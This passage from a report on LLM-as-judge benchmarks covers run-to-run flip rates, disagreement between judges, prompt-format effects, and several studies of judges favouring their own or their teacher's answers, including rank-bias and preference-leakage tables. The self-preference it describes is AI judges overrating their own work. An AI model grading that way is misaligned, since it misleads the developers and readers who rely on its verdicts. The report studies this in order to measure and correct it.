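| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Incomplete | 0% | 53% |

(The ranges reflect different ways of breaking exact ties.)

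The judges differed mainly in how many items they gave inconsistent verdicts on. Haiku was inconsistent on only about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons, but its flip rate on those was 34%, close to the other judges' 38% to 40%. Haiku's overall flip rate may be low partly because Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a host stores a reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. Any cached verdicts would have lowered the flip rates. Gemini's rate is also specific to this experiment, which ran it with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits.

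On MT-Bench, a comparison between two models flips if the higher-scoring model changes from one run to another, or if a lead becomes a tie or a tie becomes a lead. Between runs, 0.7% of first-turn comparisons flipped for Haiku, 5.4% for Gemini, 12.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 14.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals. Each judge had the same top model in every run, and no model moved from beating the reference overall to losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five never changed. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, however, a developer whose model was near third place could have moved it into or out of the top three by rerunning the test. Haiku had a low flip rate, but its few changed verdicts were enough to swap two models that were nearly tied for fifth place.

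### How much of the noise floor comes from the prompts

A ranking can stay the same every time the judge is re-run and still depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. Ayyagari examines this with adjacent-position separability, which estimates how often two neighbouring models would keep their order if the prompts and the judge's run were drawn again. For Arena-Hard, Ayyagari randomly draws 500 prompts from the original 500, allowing repeats, takes one of the ten verdicts for each, and recalculates both models' win rates. This is repeated 20,000 times. If the higher-ranked model stays ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws, the two models count as indistinguishable.

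With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were indistinguishable, as were four of nine on AlpacaEval 2. Most of this uncertainty came from the finite set of prompts. When Ayyagari averaged Gemini's ten verdicts on each prompt, which removes most of the judge's randomness, six Arena-Hard pairs were still indistinguishable. When the prompts stayed fixed and only the verdicts varied, the number fell to three. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's randomness to the uncertainty from the prompts changed the number of indistinguishable pairs only once, by one pair.

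Depending on the judge, random variation in the verdicts alone left the order of three or four pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard in doubt, and allowing for other prompts raised the number to six or seven. For this group of models, Ayyagari puts the noise floor at about 3 percentage points of win rate on Arena-Hard and 0.2 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. Anand's higher noise floor for MT-Bench also accounts for a change of judge.

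### Replacing one judge with another

The four judges agreed less with one another than with their own repeat runs. Ayyagari measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average tau between 0.90 and 0.98. For two different judges, it ranged from 0.42 (Gemini and Sonnet 4.6) to 0.87 (Gemini and Haiku). Ten models form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.42 means that two judges ordered about 13 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.87 means about three.

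The lowest tau, 0.42, deserves little weight because it could arise by chance with only ten models. A limit of 2,048 tokens also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and some judges may penalise an unfinished answer more than others. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 among the three judges that finished it. The tau between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64 on Arena-Hard and 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the AlpacaEval 2 results are the safer guide to how far these judges disagree about complete answers. The cut-off answers are less of a problem for the re-runs, because each judge saw the same text every time.

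The average MT-Bench score was 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A developer that compared its own model's score with a rival's score copied from a report that used a different judge could therefore report a gap of almost two points between equally good models.

Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings that a reader might expect, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the lighter Flash-Lite. Nine came from developers' product tiers or model generations, four from public leaderboards and two from Ayyagari's own expectations. Twelve of the 15 held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that scored the models involved.

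In two of the seven failures, every judge preferred the unexpected model in every run. Counting these, ten comparisons had the same winner throughout. In two other failures, all the judges favoured the same model overall, but one judge's preference varied between runs. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their expected order in four of its ten runs.

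The judges disagreed about the winner in the remaining three comparisons. In one, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. In another, the Gemini judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5 to the older Opus 4.1 in every run, Haiku split five to five, and each Sonnet judge preferred the older model in six of ten runs. A developer announcing Opus 4.5 could have reported a clear improvement or a slight decline, depending on the judge it chose.

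Ayyagari selected the orderings, so eight out of 15 is not an estimate of how many published claims would hold up. Several of the orderings also pair models from different product tiers, which should be easier to tell apart than the close rivals in a launch table.

### The same total from different verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) looked more closely at a single pair of models, using saved answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. It chose from five labels, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to classify each prompt as a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. On her overall scale from 0 to 100, 50 means the models are level.

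In October 2026 she ran a pinned snapshot of the judge at temperature zero, with all runs on the same day. Three runs with Arena-Hard's standard instructions gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but between any two of them the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Most changes were to or from a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other.

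The total changed so little between runs that GPT-4.1 mini stayed slightly ahead of o3-mini each time, but its rank on a longer leaderboard was less stable. Yorke combined each run with Arena-Hard's published judgments of 27 other models and used the benchmark's own scoring method. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three identical runs, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of one another. A developer that happened to get the second run could truthfully have claimed a top-ten place.

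Yorke then varied the judge's instructions in three ways. She replaced Arena-Hard's criteria with ones that put accuracy first, asked for a verdict label with no reasoning, and added a sentence describing the prompts as coding tasks. She tested every combination of these changes, which made eight setups including the standard one. She ran the standard setup three times and each of the others twice.

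| Setup | Change in total from standard | Outcomes that differ from standard | Outcomes that change when the setup is re-run | Difference beyond re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 points |
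| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 points |

Some outcomes would have changed even if the instructions had stayed the same, so the last column subtracts the average re-run disagreement of the two setups. For label-only verdicts, the result is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) ÷ 2, or 28.2 points.

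Asking the judge for the label alone lowered GPT-4.1 mini's total by 4.09 points to 49.4, which put o3-mini nominally ahead. The judge seldom switched from one winner to the other, but it called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. The label-only instructions also left out the standard requests to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning before the verdict. An evaluator who wanted only repeatable verdicts would choose one of the label-only setups, but the experiment doesn't show that they are more accurate.

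The accuracy-first criteria, by contrast, moved the total by only half a point but changed more outcomes than re-running could explain. The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, for which it was false. Across all 17 runs, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome.

In an earlier experiment, from May 2026, Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges under the standard instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than a repeat with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the total by 3.97 points. Each new judge ran only once, with somewhat different code and settings, so the judge models may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that checked its total with Gemini alone would have concluded that the choice of judge hardly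 mattered.

Unstable verdicts were concentrated among the close calls. Another run changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the standard setup had rated the two answers as level, and about 5% of the time when it had clearly preferred one. A clear preference could still be wrong. One programming prompt included three worked examples, so Yorke could test the models' code on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but in May the standard judge gave the failing program a decisive win. A repeat in August reversed the verdict. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it illustrates why examples of prompts that a model "won" are weaker evidence than the total.

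### Why flip rates differ between experiments

Yorke's 21.2% is more than twice the highest pairwise flip rate in Ayyagari's experiment. Yorke offers several possible reasons. The first is that she chose two models whose published comparison was close to even, which produces many close calls. Ayyagari's judges compared mostly much newer models with 2023 versions of GPT-4, and many of those comparisons were probably easy.

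A pilot by Ayyagari supports this explanation. When Haiku directly compared answers by two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, its flip rate was about 2.9%, more than 20 times the 0.13% in the main experiment. The pilot used a smaller set of prompts and a different verdict format, so the closeness of the models may not explain the whole difference.

Each of Yorke's outcomes also depends on two verdicts, and a change in either can alter the outcome. If each verdict independently changed 5% of the time, at least one would change on about 10% of prompts, still well below 21.2%. Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most, because the re-run rates for her label-only setups, 2.0% to 7.0%, fall within Ayyagari's range. This is less convincing because Ayyagari's judges also had to write an explanation before each verdict.

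A judge also has less room to vary when it can check an answer against a reference. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduces a set of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts. Software pairs each item in a model's list with the closest item in the reference list, and the judge decides only whether the two match, as "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" do. Four judges of very different sizes marked one model's answers. They ranked the answers in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96, and their scores differed by an average of no more than 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

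This result is good evidence that a small, cheap judge can do this job, but weaker evidence about leaderboards, because the test covered only one model and did not repeat any judge's run. A difference of 0.024 is 2.4 points on the benchmark's percentage scale, which is larger than Claude Opus 4.7's 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.6. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not test whether a new judge would be equally strict with both models.

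The type of score can also make a judge look consistent. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate chatbots' replies for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. When GPT-5-mini rated the saved replies of five models three more times, the standard deviation of each model's average score was between 0.003 and 0.066. Averages can hide changes in individual ratings, as they did in Yorke's experiment, but the average is what matters for ranking models.

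Re-running the judge is more likely to change the order of two models when their scores are close. In one of the benchmark's two kinds of conversation, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 3.58 for safety and a LLaVA model averaged 2.03, a lead far too large for a re-run to reverse. In the other, Llama 3.2 90B averaged 2.50 and the same LLaVA model averaged 2.49. Each average varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the order of these two models could easily change.

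Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, found the same pattern in a benchmark for the German public sector. They ran GPT-4o mini ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gaps between neighbouring models were typically about the same size, so the authors recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

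When Dalerci and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges, the scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, GPT-4o mini. The judges applied different standards. For example, GPT-4o mini tended to reject a causal claim unless the source text stated the link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

Judges are least repeatable when the answers are almost the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had judges score successive versions of a table that a model had extracted from an image, with no correct version for comparison. At temperature zero, three repeated scorings agreed exactly in 68.6% of cases. The rankings of the versions also changed considerably (Kendall's *W* was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kim suspects that the requests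 went to more than one kind of server but could not confirm it. A developer comparing two slightly different versions of its own model could face a similar problem.

High repeatability is not evidence of accuracy either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the cheaper judges had reliability scores between 0.90 and 1.00 at temperature zero, and one gave the same marks every time. Yet on three of the four essay sets, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical difference between two trained human raters. Each judge tended to be too harsh or too lenient in its own way.

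## Experiments on whether judges favour their own maker's models

Developers sometimes use their own models as judges, and a judge that is lenient only with its own maker's models can rank the wrong model first. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality. If Claude compares its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 70 times out of 100, it may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70 times.

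### Telling bias from a better answer

Questions with known answers give the clearest test, because a judge has no justification for preferring its own wrong solution to a rival's right one. Most writing and advice tasks have no answer key, so researchers may ask people to compare the answers instead, which is slow and expensive.

A cheaper design has models from several families answer the same questions and then judge all the answers. Each answer gets one verdict from the model that wrote it and several from the others. The judges all read the same text, so its quality can't explain differences between their verdicts. The design can reveal bias even without an agreed standard of quality. For example, if one model prefers its own summary to another's in 70% of pairs, and the other prefers its own in 55% of the same pairs, the shares add up to 125%. They can't exceed 100% if both models are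 judging accurately, so at least one is overrating itself.

Researchers can also adjust for answer quality statistically. *Play Favorites* (2025) predicts a judge's score from a third party's score for the same answer, and counts any extra score the judge gives itself or its family as bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference by using panels in which no judge scores its own answers.

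### Early results and a stricter control

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, and tended to favour its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them.

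Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In another test, they attached false labels to the summaries. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled with their own name, but the labels had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2. The judges were also unreliable. GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its choices when the order of the summaries was swapped, and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

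Tests with known answers suggest that much self-preference is legitimate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they examined cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Its own answer was seldom the wrong one, but when it was, the model still picked it 86% of the time.

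A judge that can't solve a problem may be bad at spotting anyone's wrong solution to it, so the 86% may not show favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by re-running four earlier experiments, including the two above. Wherever the judge's own answer was worse, they replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer and measured how much the judge's vote changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

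The summarising result disappeared under the control. On the two collections, GPT-4's average probability of voting for its own inferior summary was 49% and 47%, about 18 and 23 percentage points lower than for other models' inferior summaries. These figures rest on only 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior. Some larger judges still showed a clear bias. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.

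For a leaderboard, the excess over the control is the more important number, because only unequal error rates can create a false lead. This excess may still understate the problem. Roytburg and colleagues drew replacement answers from every available model that had failed the same question. If some came from models in the judge's family, the comparison would hide a preference for the whole family, which a developer could exploit when choosing a judge.

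### The same answers under newer judges

More recent models show self-preference too, and its size varies greatly from judge to judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias is

rank bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the model itself.

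If a model ranks its own answer second and the other models rank it fifth on average, the rank bias is 3. The average bias across all models was 1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The middle columns below are calculated from the win rates and biases in the paper.

| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from the other seven | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
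| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's bias towards itself is more serious than Claude Opus 5's, because its own verdicts moved it from the middle of the ranking to among the leaders. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put it near the top, so its own verdicts could raise it by only about one place.

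Ansari and colleagues reported these results before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so the outside judges' ranking is not proof of medical quality. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it when answering and reward it when judging, and that preference may sometimes be correct. The bias fell from 1.22 places to between 0.53 and 0.62 when the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients, so readers cannot correct other results by subtracting 1.22.

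Self-preference persists even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet when programs had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as those written by unrelated models. When the programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest. A likely reason is that a model that misreads a problem when writing a program misreads it again when judging.

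Other judges in that experiment had ratios much closer to 1, and Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.8. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient with themselves. A developer therefore can't assume its judge is biased or fair, and has to measure the judge's bias on the task in question.

In Ayyagari's comparison of four judges on Arena-Hard, the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while the three Claude judges, which are related to neither model, ranked Qwen higher. Self-preference may also explain this difference, but the judges may instead have differed over the answers that the length limit had cut off. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

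In the same experiment, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Opus's answers were about 43% shorter, so a bias towards long answers may have outweighed any bias towards Claude models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports a related bias on tasks drawn from its own work, where models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to let a model judge whether it has matched an expert. It is weaker evidence of bias in comparisons between two models, because a judge might like other AI-written text as much as its own.

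### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a model on answers written by an older or stronger one, and the student then answers in some of the same ways as its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting bias "preference leakage", which is also the title of their paper. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

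For each student, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate,

where the average covers its own teacher and the other student's teacher. The score for a pair is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is (62 − 50) ÷ 50, or 24%, and the choice of judge decides the winner. The students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral 7B had a score of 23.6%. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, however, it was −0.1%. All the large scores involved Gemini, so the habits of one judge may explain much of the effect.

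The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Another model in the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same maker, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The training method also affected the score, which fell to 5.2% when the teachers only picked the better of two answers instead of writing answers to imitate.

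The teachers recognised their students' writing no better than chance, so recognition can't explain this bias. But a small classifier trained to do this identified the right group of students 82% of the time, so the text did contain traces of the teacher. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

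Preference leakage makes it harder to find a neutral judge. A start-up might use an OpenAI judge because OpenAI made neither the start-up's model nor the baseline, but the judge may still favour the start-up's model if it was trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The bias can also help a competitor whose model was trained on the judge's answers. Developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for readers to tell whether a model was trained this way.

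### When the developer owns the grader

The choice of judge could affect published results on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and a judge decides which criteria each reply meets. In a 2026 version, the judge is GPT-5.4, so an OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's models and their rivals.

Pombal and colleagues measured how different judges would change HealthBench scores. Their reference was the majority vote of five judges from different model families, and they corrected for each judge's general strictness. When GPT-5 was the judge, its own score was 4.6 points above the reference on a 100-point scale and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 2.0 points above, so GPT-5 gained 2.6 points relative to Claude. GPT-5 still gained 0.4 points relative to Claude when Claude was the judge, but it lost 7.8 points when Gemma 3 27B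 was the judge.

GPT-5's advantage from grading itself is larger than many leads in launch tables. However, the reference came from other models and not from doctors, so the experiment can't establish which judge was right about GPT-5. Two outside judges moved the same comparison in opposite directions, so trying only one isn't enough.

Judges agree only moderately with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive judges with the majority of human raters on a HealthBench sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority on 70.4% of criteria, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. Because these are totals, a judge could still err more often on some models' replies than on others.

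Outsiders can try another judge with Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software that lets the user choose the judge. Its default is GPT-4o mini, so two teams can both report a "HealthBench score" that came from different judges. Scores also depend on the rest of the set-up. In September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores in its system card to correct a misconfiguration.

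Google's olympiad results for Gemini 3 Deep Think had a better safeguard, since independent experts confirmed the gold-medal result that a Gemini judge had awarded. That check supports the claim about Google's own model. To support the claim that the model outperforms a rival, experts would also have to check the rival's answers, in case the judge had marked them too harshly.

Comparisons of alignment (how well models behave as people intend) are probably more vulnerable to a biased judge because they seldom have an answer key. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about following instructions. A system card that ranks models on honesty or flattery should therefore name the judge, report how well it agrees with people on each model separately, and include the same comparison run with judges from other makers.

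A second judge can't settle every dispute about such a table. When OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores, it also noted that it had updated some of the card's alignment evaluations, so older figures may not be comparable with newer ones. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether some of the behaviour the card treats as better alignment is good news. A different grader wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

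### What each remedy leaves in place

Hiding the models' names is easy, but it doesn't hide their style or opinions. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding them had not reduced it. By contrast, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections rather than written answers, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. Names are therefore worth hiding, but hiding them may be enough only when the answers reveal little about their author.

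Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is another inexpensive remedy with mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found that it reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member. In the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict on itself was one of eight, so its bias of 2.94 places improved its average place by only 2.94 ÷ 8, or 0.37. That was enough to put Sol ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with an average place of 4.30 against 4.39. Without each model's verdict on itself, Sonnet is ahead, at 4.47 against 4.67. An evaluator can make this correction at no extra cost, and could also drop judges' verdicts on models from their own family.

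Panels do much less about errors that the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on language questions that 100 people had each answered. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation *r*, then

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 2.1. The experiment's own estimates were between 2.0 and 2.5. The panel was not meaningfully more accurate than its best judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that using judges from different model families did not by itself make their errors independent when they shared a prompt.

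Errors that judges share don't necessarily favour the developer, so a panel can reduce self-preference without becoming much more accurate. But shared errors can favour a model whose answers match the judges' common preferences. In the medical experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, even after adjusting for which model wrote it. Adding judges with the same preference would not remove the advantage of longer answers.

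Human marking can expose errors that all the judges share, as long as people mark a sample of each model's answers. It can also help to correct a judge. Using human verdicts, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Rewriting the answers did not reduce this difference, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

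The main limit on a human audit is its size. In the earlier example of a false 1.5-point lead, the judge accepted 15% of one model's wrong answers and 10% of the other's. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, people would need to mark about 680 wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only three in ten answers were wrong in that example, so they would need a random sample of nearly 2,300 answers per model. An audit of 100 answers could catch a judge that badly misgrades one model's answers, but it would probably miss a bias of this size.

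## Experiments that change the prompt, the settings or the agent software

Even on tests that need no judge, scores can change with the wording of the question, the model's settings and the software around it. Researchers measure such effects by keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing the rest of the set-up.

### Four ways to ask the same question

A GPQA-Diamond prompt needs only the question, its four options and an instruction, but the four public harnesses that Epoch AI compared differ in almost everything besides the question. One difference is the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message.

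| Harness | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness | Give the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step and end with a line such as "Answer: B" | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | End with a line such as "Answer: B" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

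The simple-evals software gives older OpenAI models a generic one-line system message, two Claude models a long one, and reasoning models (which think at length before they answer) none. Two models in the same table can therefore receive different prompts from the same software.

In Epoch AI's trial, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that shares its name with one of the harnesses. Epoch AI could not distinguish those averages statistically, but this does not rule out an effect. Miller estimates that a 198-question test reliably detects only gaps of 7.5 points or more, even if each model answers every question ten times. A prompt that gave one model an extra 3 points would probably go undetected, and the claims in many launch tables depend on smaller gaps than that.

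### When the format decided the ranking

Older models were far more sensitive. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. The company behind the leaderboard investigated, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results for eight models under three versions of the test. The prompts differed only in details such as a topic line and the labels "Question:" and "Choices:". The scoring methods differed more:

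- The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written some other word.
- Stanford's HELM used the text that the model produced, so any other word counted as a wrong answer.
- EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, with the letter and the text together.

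| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B led LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points in EleutherAI's harness but trailed it by 7.8 points with the original code. Contributors then revised the harness to match the original code.

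Developers made MMLU results more confusing by choosing their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts, cites a Google post about Gemini Ultra as an example.

The MMLU episode involved differences in both wording and scoring, but formatting alone can also reverse a ranking. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting details such as spacing, separators, capital letters and the numbering of options. It tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, a different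 format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time.

### Rigid marking and fragile models

Much of this apparent sensitivity may come from how software marks the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% across prompts when software compared the probabilities of the options. When a judge instead compared Gemma's written answers with the key, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. With the judge, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

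A well-written program can do as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the program could recognise equivalent expressions, and the average correlation was 0.96 with either the program or a judge.

The results on GPQA-Diamond fit the explanation less well, because the judge raised the correlation for the same four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also marked Gemma's answers to 50 of the questions and found that it was right under all 12 prompts, or wrong under all 12, on only 52% of them. Although better marking removed a large error on the easier test, the models' answers on this harder one did change with the prompt.

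*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often software could read a model's answer. Four older models answered questions from seven tests in five formats. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. When the prompt asked for bare JSON, a machine-readable format, Phi-4 usually wrapped its reply in extra formatting marks. The software could read only 2.8% of those replies, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. That failure matters to a customer who needs clean output, but the score is a poor measure of what Phi-4 knows. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left hardly any room for reasoning in the format that asked for it before the answer.

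Newer commercial models' scores vary less, but they still change with the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The table shows the average drop, in points, from the original prompt to the worst alteration of each kind.

| Model | Typos and similar changes to words | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Rewording |
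|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

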